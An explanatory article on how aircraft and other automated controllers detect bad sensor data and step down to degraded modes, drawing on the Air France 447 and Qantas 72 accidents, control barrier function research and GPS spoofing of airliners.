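# Degraded modes in safety-critical automation: how controllers step down when they lose their sensors, and how operators are told

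## What a degraded mode is, and why protections depend on sensors

A degraded mode is a way of operating in which an automatic controller still works but offers fewer protections or functions than normal. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, are one example. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. The computers normally keep this angle below the stalling value, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. They can do this only while they measure the angle and the airspeed correctly. When those measurements become doubtful, the computers switch to a simpler set of rules, and under some of those rules the same pull on the stick can stall the aircraft.

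Whether the protections are active changes how pilots should use the stick. Airbus (2023) tells crews who suddenly need all the aircraft's manoeuvrability, for instance to avoid terrain, to pull the stick fully back and rely on the protection. It also tells them to start the stall recovery procedure at once if a stall warning sounds, because the warning may mean that the aircraft has reverted to an unprotected "law", Airbus's word for the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Pulling the stick fully back is dangerous under an unprotected law, so the pilot has to know which law is in force.

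The terms below apply to cars, ships, drones and medical devices as well as aircraft. A controller is a device, now mostly software, that reads measurements of a machine and issues commands to it many times a second. The measurements come from sensors, such as a vane that turns with the airflow, a camera, a satellite receiver or a glucose probe under the skin. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles, distances or other conditions within which the machine is safe, and envelope protection is a control function that refuses or corrects commands that would take the machine outside it. Designers differ on how firm this protection should be. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an overview on an aviation-safety reference site, Airbus computers cap what the pilot can command, whereas the Boeing 777 makes the controls heavier near the limit but lets the pilot push through. Both approaches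 depend on reliable sensor data. A reversion is the switch, usually automatic, from the normal mode to a degraded one. Annunciation is the lights, messages, sounds and vibrations that alert the operator to a reversion.

### A promise with a condition attached

In an invented example, a wing stalls at an angle of attack of 15 degrees and the sensor is never wrong by more than one degree. A controller that keeps the measured angle at or below 14 degrees then keeps the true angle at or below 15. This no longer holds if the sensor can be wrong by more. If the sensor's vane stuck at 6 degrees, the wing could reach 20 degrees while the measurement stayed within the limit.

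Envelope protections in general have this conditional form: if the measurement error stays below a bound, the system stays inside its envelope. Control theorists write it with a function h that measures the remaining margin. For a machine in state x (its position, speed, attitude and so on), h(x) is positive inside the envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. To stay inside, the controller issues only commands for which

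dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. Far from the edge the margin may shrink quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. An h for which such commands always exist is a control barrier function, and a software layer that alters commands just enough to satisfy the inequality is a safety filter.

The inequality contains the true state x, while a real controller has only an estimate of it, x̂. Most safety filters nonetheless assume perfect knowledge of the state, as Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out. How much of the promise survives an imperfect estimate is the subject of work by Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. They suppose that the estimate is never further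 than δ from the truth, and they require a little more of each command: dh/dt must exceed −α(h) by an extra amount, which grows with the strength of the controls' effect on the margin. A wrong estimate then acts like a disturbance on the command, because the controller issues the command that suits x̂ instead of the one that suits x, and the extra amount absorbs disturbances up to a certain size. Their theorem has two thresholds, ε₁ and a larger ε₂:

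- If δ ≤ ε₁, a system that starts inside the envelope stays there.
- If ε₁ < δ ≤ ε₂, the system stays inside an inflated envelope, h(x) ≥ −ξ for some positive ξ. It may cross the real edge, but only by a limited amount.
- If δ > ε₂, the theorem promises nothing.

If the controller's output also changes at a bounded rate everywhere, the guarantee holds however large the error is, but the inflated envelope keeps growing with the error. Past some point the envelope includes states that no designer would call safe, so the guarantee no longer ensures safety.

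The filter can compute its commands without knowing δ, but δ must be known to tell which line of the theorem applies. Its value has to come from outside the mathematics, either from the sensor's specification or from comparison with other sensors, and the specification doesn't help when the sensor has just iced over.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor and fed it position estimates that always put it further from the walls than it was. With an ordinary filter, the robot left the corridor at an error setting of just 0.1, in a corridor with a half-width of 1. With the robust filter at a strong setting and the same error, it stayed so close to the centre line that it hardly followed its planned path, so protecting against bad data can reduce performance even when the data is nearly accurate.

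An earlier formulation by Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, puts the error bound into the inequality, so the required margin grows in proportion to the bound. If the bound is large enough, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality. Dean and colleagues write that programmers often get around this by adding a slack term, which allows the inequality to be violated at a high penalty. The software then always returns a command, even if the guarantee no longer holds, and nobody outside the software will notice unless someone monitors the slack.

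### Carry on, stop or step down

When a controller can no longer rely on its sensor data, it can keep using the bad data, shut down, or step down to a mode that needs less of the data.

A protection that keeps running on false data can fail to act when the machine needs it, if the sensor reads too low, or act with full authority when nothing is wrong, if the sensor reads too high. Airbus explains in its safety magazine how crews were to respond when angle-of-attack vanes jammed at a consistently high value. They were to leave one of the three air data units running and switch off the other two, which forces the aircraft into a degraded mode called alternate law and disables the protection. This was the safest option while the data was false. Airbus counts a single case in more than 300 million flight hours for one design of sensor plate, but the US Department of Transportation still required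 the A320 family's flight manuals to include emergency procedures for abnormal activation, and later ordered operators to replace certain sensors.

Stopping is the natural response for a machine that can safely stand still. An industrial robot, for example, can freeze and wait for a technician. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air, and even with every engine off somebody has to fly it to the ground. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, classes a failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" as catastrophic unless other guidance defines it otherwise. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane creates another hazard.

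The remaining option is to step down, giving up some protection in order to keep control. The pilot then has to take over whatever the computers no longer do, which is often more than the protection. On the Boeing 777, according to SKYbrary, any reversion also removes the autopilot and makes the elevator and rudder more sensitive at some airspeeds. The change may come without warning and leaves the crew with more to do in a less forgiving aircraft, though crews usually manage. In July 2026 a British Airways A320 approaching Heathrow lost an air data unit, and its crew flew it in alternate law through two stall warnings and landed safely, according to the French accident investigator BEA's preliminary notice, *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*.

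### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault sends it to a harmless state, and fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault. Train brakes that clamp when the air line breaks are fail-safe. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational, at least for basic steering.

Aviation uses the term "fail-safe" more broadly. The FAA bases its rules for aircraft systems on what it calls the fail-safe design concept, which includes backup systems that "enable continued function", a property other engineers call fail-operational. A designer must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA lists eleven techniques for meeting this requirement, including isolating systems from each other, telling the crew about failures and giving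 them procedures to follow. It warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

Most fail-operational designs rely on redundancy, which the FAA defines as more than one independent means of doing the same job. An Airbus A330 has five flight control computers, and any one of them can fly the aircraft in the most basic control law. Sensors are also redundant. Airbus says the autopilot and automatic thrust on A320-family aircraft need at least two independent airspeed sources that agree, unless the aircraft has a later modification. With that modification, the computers also estimate airspeed, mainly from the angle of attack, the load on the wings and the aircraft's weight and configuration, and can check the last remaining airspeed source against that estimate.

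Under the FAA's definitions, failures count as one if the designer cannot show that they are independent. Three airspeed probes that ice over together are therefore a single failure. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it is the main way redundant sensors fail.

Most degraded modes combine the two ideas. Basic control keeps working after the fault, so it is fail-operational, but the protection on top of it is lost. This is a reasonable tradeoff as long as somebody notices that the protection is gone.

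### From bad data to a new mode, and back

A complete response to doubtful data has six steps. The controller, or a monitor beside it, detects that the data is bad, chooses a mode that the remaining data can support, switches to it, and announces the change. It then hands control to a person or brings the machine to a safe stop. At some point, perhaps only after landing, it returns to normal.

Detection comes first because a fault can use up redundancy without anyone knowing. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects or announces it when it occurs. Its guidance gives an example in which a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can be latent. If the chance that the latent failure is already present is 1 in 1,000, and the other failure occurs at a rate of one in a million per flight hour, the combined rate is about one in a billion per flight hour, which the FAA associates with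 "extremely improbable". If the second component fails ten times as often, the chance of a latent failure must fall to 1 in 10,000 to keep the combined rate the same. Designers can therefore achieve the same safety with more reliable parts or faster detection.

US aviation regulations (eCFR) require the announcement of a degraded mode to be clear and unambiguous and to reach the crew in a way that fits the urgency of the task. FAA guidance adds that a warning calling for immediate action should come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent a catastrophe. It also calls for manufacturers to treat the loss of an annunciation as a failure condition in its own right.

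The engineering method is weakest at the handover to the crew. If a safety case depends on the crew taking some action, the manufacturer must verify that the indication will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Although hardware failure rates are given to nine decimal places, the FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put numbers on crew error. Instead, once specialists judge the indication recognisable and the workload tolerable, the analysis may assume the crew will take that action.

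Sensors that have failed may recover for ten seconds and then fail again. If the controller switched modes each time, the way it responds to the operator would keep changing. Designers therefore often make the degraded mode latch, meaning that it stays in force after the inputs recover, until a reset or the end of the operation.

A controller can make two opposite errors when deciding whether to revert to a degraded mode. It can step down unnecessarily, taking protection away from an operator who had no problem until then, or it can fail to step down and keep full authority over the machine while acting on false data. A stricter test for bad data misses fewer failures but causes more needless reversions, so reducing both errors requires better information. The FAA asks designers to reduce both, within what current technology allows.

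Rober and colleagues show the same tension inside a single safety filter. On a four-legged robot crossing a field of obstacles, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position led a standard filter into a collision. Filters that require one command to be safe for every position the robot might be in can be too cautious. If the robot could be slightly left or slightly right of an obstacle's centre, steering left suits some of the possible positions and steering right suits the others, so the filter holds the robot back. For a walking robot, being held back needlessly is the less serious error. In an airliner, both errors are serious. A needless reversion leaves the crew with a harder aircraft to fly, possibly at night and in cloud, and a missed one can leave them pulling back on the stick while the protection pushes the nose down.

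## How a controller decides that its sensors are wrong

A controller can check a measurement against the limits of what is physically possible, the same sensor's previous value, other sensors of the same kind, or a value calculated from different quantities. It cannot check the measurement against the true value, so it misses a fault when the false measurement passes the comparison.

### Checks on one sensor, and why there are usually three

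A range check rejects values that the machine should not reach in service. The flight control computers of the Airbus A330 leave normal law (the control rules with full protection) if the angle of attack they are using falls outside the range −10 to +30 degrees. A rate check rejects changes that are too fast. An airliner that lost 30 knots in one second would be braking at about 1.6 g, far more than drag can produce in cruise, so a drop of that size almost certainly comes from the sensor. Many sensor units also test themselves and attach a status flag to their data, and the A330's computers ignore any value flagged "invalid".

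Range, rate and validity checks don't help with a sensor that fails to a believable value. A vane stuck at 6 degrees stays in range, never changes too fast, and keeps its "valid" flag unless the unit has some other way to detect the fault. A second vane would reveal a disagreement but not which vane is wrong, while a third would let the controller vote.

A common way to vote is to take the median, the middle of the three values. If three sensors read 272, 272 and 97 knots, the median gives the correct speed, 272, while the average gives 214. One faulty sensor cannot move the median outside the range of the other two readings, however large its error.

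Healthy sensors never agree exactly, and a gust can briefly push their readings further apart. Designers therefore have the controller ignore a disagreement unless it exceeds a set threshold and lasts for a set time. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, the A330's computers compare three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second and reject a source only if it has differed from the median by more than the threshold for over a second. The rejection lasts for the rest of the flight, and the crew gets no message about it.

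### The A330's vote on airspeed

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, open tubes that face the airflow. Air rammed into the tube has a higher pressure than the surrounding air, and the computers derive the speed from the two pressures. The A330 has three of these probes, each with its own processing chain. Where ice crystals are dense, usually above 30,000 feet, they can collect inside a tube faster than its heater melts them. The measured pressure then drops towards that of the surrounding air, and the calculated speed falls with it until the tube clears, generally after a minute or two.

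The investigation of Air France 447, an A330 lost over the Atlantic in 2009, set out what the primary flight control computers do with the three speeds. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), they follow these rules:

- They normally use the median.
- If one speed strays too far from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining pair.
- If the remaining pair then diverges too far, they reject both and change to alternate 2 law, which has no angle-of-attack protection.
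- Whatever the comparisons show, they also change to alternate 2 law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

BEA also calculated how a blocked probe would affect the instruments of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet. If the blockage cut the measured Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3, the indicated airspeed would drop from 272 knots to 97.

Suppose one probe ices and the three readings are 272, 272 and 97. The computers discard the 97 and stay in normal law, using the average of the other two. If a second probe ices some minutes later, the remaining pair reads 272 and 97, and the computers reject both and leave normal law.

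If two probes ice at the same moment and the readings are 272, 97 and 97 knots, the median is 97. The computers then reject the correct probe as the outlier, and the two that remain agree. If the computers only compared the probes, the aircraft would stay in normal law with a speed reading 175 knots too low. Only the 30-knot monitor detects the error, because the voted speed has fallen much faster than an aircraft can slow down. The monitor cannot identify the correct probe, so the computers have to revert.

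Something similar happened on Air France 447. The speed from the first officer's probe fell at about 2:10:04, and the speed from the captain's probe fell at almost the same time, for less than a second. That brief overlap disconnected the autopilot, triggered the computers' pitot monitor and put the aircraft into alternate law for the rest of the flight. The third speed dropped about two seconds later. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after entering alternate law, and the crew had not recognised that it was stalled.

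If two probes drifted down together at 25 knots per second, they would take seven seconds to get from 272 to 97 knots. The voted speed would never fall by 30 knots in one second, so it would stay within the monitor's limit. The computers would reject the correct probe once its reading was far enough from the other two, which would still agree with each other. None of the four rules would trigger a reversion, so the computers would keep full authority over the aircraft while using a false speed. A drift therefore only has to be slower than the monitor's limit to escape these checks, and seven seconds gives a crew little time to notice it.

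Wrong sensors do sometimes agree in service, although ice crystals probably seldom block two tubes at exactly the same pace. BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s. An autopilot came back on in seven of them, and in two of those seven the measured speeds matched but were wrong. BEA warns that an autopilot using such speeds could move the control surfaces in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed. In two of the 13 cases the automatic thrust never disconnected, and engine fan speed swung between 48% and 100%, presumably because the system was responding to false speeds. Angle-of-attack vanes can fail in the same way, as on Lufthansa 1829 in 2014, when two froze and outvoted the third.

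### Why a third sensor may add little

Voting works well against independent failures. Suppose each of three probes fails on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. Two particular probes then fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights, and since there are three possible pairs, some pair fails about three times in 100 million. A common-mode failure, such as icing, that occurs once in 100,000 flights would be more than 300 times as frequent, so it would account for nearly all the double failures. A fourth probe of the same design would hardly change this.

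Separate heater controls don't necessarily help either. On the A330, three independent computers control the probe heaters, one for each set of probes, and BEA found no malfunction in any of them. Ice crystals can block a probe even when its heater is working, because there are more crystals than the heater can melt. Airbus did use different designs elsewhere in the A330's flight controls. The ATSB notes that the primary and secondary flight control computers have different hardware and software, and that separate teams wrote the software for the two halves of each computer, which check each other. These measures protect against a fault in a computer, but ice crystals in a cloud can still block all the identical probes.

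### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap in it

The A330's designers knew that two wrong sensors could outvote a correct one because they had seen it happen with angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft has one of these sensors on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft sideslips, or flies slightly sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same direction. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, both right-hand values were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct value from the left.

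Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. In the new version the computers averaged the values from sensor 1 on the left and sensor 2 on the right, and limited how fast the result could change. If either value strayed too far from the median of all three sensors, the computers stopped using both and held the last good result for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest the aircraft could use an old angle of attack while manoeuvring. The computers then had to take a fresh sample before they could hold a value again. They didn't compare that sample with the median or limit its rate of change. Only the slower one-second test for a persistently wrong source was still running.

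On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes, for every quantity it measured. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit's processor was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked the false air data, including the angle of attack, as valid and sent the crew no relevant fault message. Its inertial half, which measures attitude and motion, did report a fault. The crew also received many other warnings, most of them spurious.

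Two minutes later, a spike in the angle-of-attack reading started a 1.2-second hold. The spike lasted less than a second, too short for the computers to reject the unit. Another spike was present when the hold ended, and the computers accepted it as valid. They averaged the false 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from the other side and got about 26 degrees. The spike alone would have been outside the permitted band of −10 to +30 degrees, but the average was inside it.

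Two protective functions then responded to a false angle-of-attack value and together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

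The spare computers did not protect against this. The two halves of the first computer had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, so their results disagreed and the computer stopped controlling the elevators. Another computer took over and received the same data. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down again, less severely.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The spiking fault had occurred three times in more than 128 million operating hours of that type of air data unit. The ATSB calls the algorithm "very effective" in general, and the accident rate stayed within the certification limit for a hazardous effect, one step below catastrophic. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one such event in a billion flight hours. In its safety assessment, it identified only one way a false dive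 could happen, two air data units giving the same wrong angle at once, and calculated that this was rare enough to meet the target. The calculation didn't cover what happened in the accident, where a single faulty unit was enough. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis didn't list repeated undetected spikes, and Airbus knew of spikes but had seen very few on any one flight.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off both halves of an air data unit if its inertial half reported a fault. As a longer-term fix, it changed the software (ATSB, 2011). The new algorithm still averages sensors 1 and 2, but without the 1.2-second hold. Additional checks compare the three values, and a new monitor looks for a value that oscillates. If it finds one, the computers reject the unit supplying it for the rest of the flight, and the warning system no longer issues spurious stall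 warnings from that unit's data. The oscillation monitor matters most here because each spike was too short to fail the old one-second test, however many there were.

### Checking the sensors against physics

A vote cannot expose a cause that affects every probe, so some monitors calculate the quantity from different measurements. In steady flight the lift of the wings equals the aircraft's weight W multiplied by the load factor n, which is 1 in level flight and higher in a turn or pull-up. Lift is also ½ρV²SC_L, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that rises with the angle of attack until the wing approaches a stall. Solving for speed gives

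V = √(2nW / (ρ S C_L)).

The wing area is known, and the computers can estimate the weight from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Accelerometers measure the load factor, and the lift coefficient comes from the angle-of-attack vane's reading combined with flight-test data for the wing. Airspeed indicators use a fixed sea-level air density, so a backup for the indicated speed doesn't need a measurement of the actual density, ρ, at least until corrections for high Mach numbers matter.

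With this formula, a controller can tell immediately that the iced probes BEA described are wrong. Lift depends on the square of speed, so an aircraft flying level at 272 knots would need a lift coefficient nearly eight times as high to stay level at 97 knots. No airliner wing can reach that in its cruise shape. If the angle of attack has hardly changed, the speed hasn't either, however many probes agree on 97 knots.

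BEA's calculation contains other clues of this kind. As the Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the computed outside air temperature rises from −54 °C to −31 °C, and the computed wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind. Recordings from nearly all of the 13 comparable events also show temperature jumps of ten to twenty degrees. A monitor could test for such jumps, although their size depends on how badly the probe is blocked.

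Airbus based its first backup speed display on angle of attack after cases in which contamination affected the air data and the system could not isolate the faulty source, its vice-president for training and flight operations told FlightGlobal. The display also replaced barometric altitude with altitude from satellite navigation, which an attacker can jam or falsify. In Airbus's safety magazine, Barthe (2007) explained that the speed scale meant crews did not have to fly by printed tables of pitch and thrust. The display was optional on the A320, A330 and A340 and standard on the A380.

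The early scale showed coloured bands instead of a number, and crews could use it only below 25,000 feet. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a newer version that shows the calculated speed in knots. The figure is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display strikes through its last digit so that nobody reads it as exact. Modified A320s use the same estimate to check their last remaining airspeed source. Pilots can switch back to the normal speeds when the probes recover.

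An accuracy of 15 knots is good, considering how sensitive the calculation is at altitude. BEA's figures equate one degree of angle of attack with about 25 knots in cruise and about 5 knots around take-off and approach. In cruise, a vane error of 0.6 degrees would account for all 15 knots. The estimate is more than accurate enough to distinguish 272 knots from 97, but a probe that reads 10 knots low would be within its error.

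In February 2026, 31% of the A320 family and 11% of A330s had the newer display, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). The function activates more than once a day across the fleet, which suggests that lost or unreliable airspeed is common across the airline industry, even if few pilots ever see it.

The backup speed scale has its own common-mode failure. The European regulator, EASA, explains that Airbus developed it because extreme icing can make pitot probes give false speeds. Ice can also affect angle-of-attack vanes. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required new emergency procedures for the A320 family after a finding that the backup scale could be wrong if two vanes iced up at the same time. Although the backup uses different physics, it is a less useful check if the same weather can corrupt its inputs.

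One remedy is to use equipment that ice affects differently. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a backup that can also use the engines, which are less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. The case for this is stronger on small drones, where every extra probe adds weight and cost. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) proposes estimating a drone's airspeed from its propeller's power draw and rotation speed, without a model of the whole aircraft. Engineers call estimating a quantity from other measurements analytical redundancy, as opposed to the physical redundancy of extra sensors.

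### Where to put the threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold for each of these checks, and changing it trades false alarms against missed faults. In a hypothetical fleet, a probe ices up on 100 of a million flights. A monitor compares that probe's airspeed reading with a sound probe's and reverts to a degraded mode if the two ever differ by more than the threshold. On healthy flights, the largest difference is normally distributed with a mean of 8 knots and a standard deviation of 3. On iced flights, the mean is 40 knots and the standard deviation is 10, because some blockages are slight.

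| Threshold | Needless reversions | Iced probes missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 knots | about 22,700 | 0.5 |
| 20 knots | about 32 | 2.3 |
| 26 knots | practically none | 8.1 |

With a threshold of 14 knots, the monitor misses almost nothing, but more than 99% of its reversions are false, and crews would soon learn to distrust them. Lowering the threshold from 26 knots to 20 prevents about six missed faults and causes 32 needless reversions, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five or six times as harmful as a needless reversion. Lowering it further to 14 would make sense only if a miss were more than 12,000 times as harmful.

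If the probes were more consistent and the healthy standard deviation fell from 3 knots to 2, a threshold of 16 knots would still cause 32 needless reversions but would miss 0.8 iced probes instead of 2.3.

A controller can also reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether a disagreement persists. If random noise pushes one comparison in 100 over the threshold, three in a row will exceed it by chance about once in a million, provided successive errors are independent. A long sideslip or a blocked tube produces the same error on every comparison, so waiting doesn't filter it out. The controller also has to use some value while it waits, and on Qantas 72 the danger came from the rule for ending the wait. On the same aircraft, a longer delay was useful close to the ground. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection acted only once the angle had exceeded its limit for two seconds. The computers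 rejected any source that was wrong for more than one second, so repeated spikes from one unit could not trigger a dive at that height.

Which error does less harm also depends on the function, even when functions use the same sensors. For control, the A330 uses values that one bad sensor should not be able to move far. For the stall warning, it uses the highest valid angle of attack, so one vane can trigger the warning. This makes a missed stall less likely but false warnings more likely, and the Qantas crew heard at least ten in the two minutes before the first dive. The A330 also treats all three angles of attack as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false warnings at very low speed, where the airflow is too weak to turn the vanes reliably. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped when the three angles became invalid, although the aircraft was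 still stalled, and sounded again when at least one became valid.

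## Jamming, spoofing and reversion forced by an attacker

Designers calculate the chance of a double sensor failure by assuming that sensors fail by accident. An attacker can choose which sensors to corrupt, when, and by how much, so the calculation no longer holds. One who knows a monitor's threshold can also keep the errors below it.

An attacker can force a controller into its degraded mode by making good data look bad, which removes the protection that normal mode provides. An attacker can also supply false data that passes every check, so the controller stays in normal mode with full authority.

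Jamming and spoofing affect airliners' satellite navigation daily, although the airliners are seldom the target. Most of the interference comes from armed forces around conflict zones, who often use it to defend against drones. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, found no case of a direct attack on a civil aircraft.

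### Lost signals and false signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,200 km up. The signals are weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can jam them by drowning them out, which leaves the receiver with a poor position or none. Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position, altitude or time. Aviation documents use the term GNSS for satellite navigation in general, and GPS is the American system.

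Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal. Spoofing takes longer to notice and is therefore more dangerous, according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), which adds that no cockpit alert tells the crew which of the two they are experiencing. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), part of an avionics manual, explains that false signals that only partially capture a receiver have much the same effect as jamming, so they too force a reversion. If they capture it fully and nothing detects this, the aircraft does not revert and gives misleading guidance for as long as the signals last.

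The best official series of lost GPS signals is in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. It gives 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures come from data that aircraft record automatically, so they don't depend on crews filing reports. But they may miss receivers that keep reporting a false position, and in February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing. The levelling-off in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the trend in false positions.

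Figures for spoofing are rougher. Reports of jamming to IATA rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, gives that count and quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 820 flights a day. That is close to the 806 spoofed flights on 1 August 2025 reported in OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, which cites The Telegraph. The count for the same date was 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024 and 1,444 in 2026, though single days are a crude guide to a trend.

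Forced reversion often ends safely. Suspected jamming over the North Sea region on the evening of 9 November 2026 lasted about 20 minutes and affected about 80 aircraft, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026), though another tracker counted around 50. Seven flights approaching Amsterdam had trouble with satellite navigation, but all landed safely with controllers' help. In May 2026, a King Air crashed fatally on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The preliminary report doesn't establish how far the jamming contributed, according to FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference*.

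### How one false position spreads

An airliner has ways to find its position besides satellite navigation. Its inertial reference units add up measured accelerations and rotations from a known starting point. They need no outside signal, but their error grows over hours. Radio beacons on the ground give distances and bearings. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, combines these sources.

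A false satellite position can displace correct positions from other sources. According to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, some aircraft give the satellite position precedence even when the inertial and radio positions are valid. Newer systems look for the source with the highest accuracy, but OPSGROUP warns that a spoofed receiver can report high integrity. The computer also checks the radio beacons it receives against a stored list of their locations. If it has the wrong position for the aircraft, it calculates that the beacons are too far away and rejects them. Similarly, two iced probes could outvote the good one on an A330.

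Spoofing doesn't affect older inertial units in flight, provided nobody aligned them on the ground with a false position. Hybrid units, which date from about 2010 onwards, use GPS to correct their drift, so a false GPS position can corrupt their main output. They also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing doesn't affect.

The aircraft clock gets its time and date from the satellites, and during spoofing it has jumped into the past or far into the future. Controllers and crews exchange text messages over a data link that stamps them with this time. Some ground systems reject messages with the wrong date and may then end the connection. The false time makes the radio and data link look faulty when they are working, and the crew has to go back to voice.

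Terrain warning systems have two layers. The basic layer measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, and GPS spoofing doesn't affect it. The look-ahead layer compares the aircraft's position and satellite altitude with a terrain database, so it can warn of a mountain before the ground below starts to rise. Spoofed GPS data may make this layer issue a "pull up" warning at cruising altitude, or give no warning when a mountain is ahead. EASA reports that false warnings have led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. Such a climb is more dangerous because a "pull up" warning takes priority over collision alerts about other aircraft. One control centre logged 2,021 interference reports in the first seven months of 2024, including 36 terrain-warning activations and eight uncoordinated climbs.

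The effects of spoofing can outlast the interference. A receiver stores orbit data for each satellite, with an expiry time. OPSGROUP describes how false data with a future date can stay in memory after the aircraft has left the area. The position looks right again until those satellites rise above the horizon, perhaps hours later, and the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits. The group suggests this may explain why a United flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024 had badly disrupted position tracking all the way after early spoofing. Only a full reset reliably clears the memory. A system that returns to normal as soon as its inputs look healthy can return too early.

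### What crews switch off, and what the aircraft shows

Airbus tells crews to protect the aircraft's time before they enter an affected area, to consider deselecting GPS, and to restore the systems afterwards. OPSGROUP's guidance, which defers to the manufacturer's procedures, is more detailed:

- Deselect GPS as an input to the flight management system.
- Deselect the hybrid mode of the inertial units.
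- Set the clock to its internal time.
- Stow the head-up display.
- Inhibit the look-ahead terrain function at cruising altitude, if the airline's procedures allow it.

Crews should use a waypoint, rather than a time, as the reminder to reverse these changes, because the clock may be wrong. By making the changes, crews in effect put the aircraft into a degraded mode themselves so that it won't act on false data, as A320 crews did when they switched off air data units with jammed vanes.

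Deselecting GPS does not protect the terrain warning, because the look-ahead layer takes its position straight from the receiver. OPSGROUP lists the belief that it does among pilots' common misconceptions. According to a 2024 FAA presentation, crews cannot mute or turn down the audible warnings, so they must either ignore them or fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* lets pilots inhibit nuisance terrain alerts. Each false warning makes a crew more likely to hesitate over a real one, including one from the basic layer, which still works.

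Aircraft usually show the crew when a lost GPS signal has disabled terrain protection. Airbus' *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems Operations Based on GPS Data* (2017) describes a computer that switches off its terrain functions automatically when it has no sufficiently precise position source. Crews previously had to do this by hand and could forget. OPSGROUP lists terrain failure messages among the typical signs of jamming, but crews can't always tell the cause from the message. On the Boeing 777, an amber "TERR POS" appears on the map when the navigation error estimate grows too large, and NASA's *B777 Alerting Issues* describes its relationship to GPS as "not transparent". A crew can also miss the loss of signal, as happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995.

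Spoofing defeats this kind of self-check because the false position is available and appears precise. The look-ahead layer can stay on and compare the wrong place with its database, with no sign of the error. According to IATA, spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit warning. Crews then have to infer it from a clock that jumps, an impossible wind reading, or a handheld receiver that doesn't match the aircraft's own.

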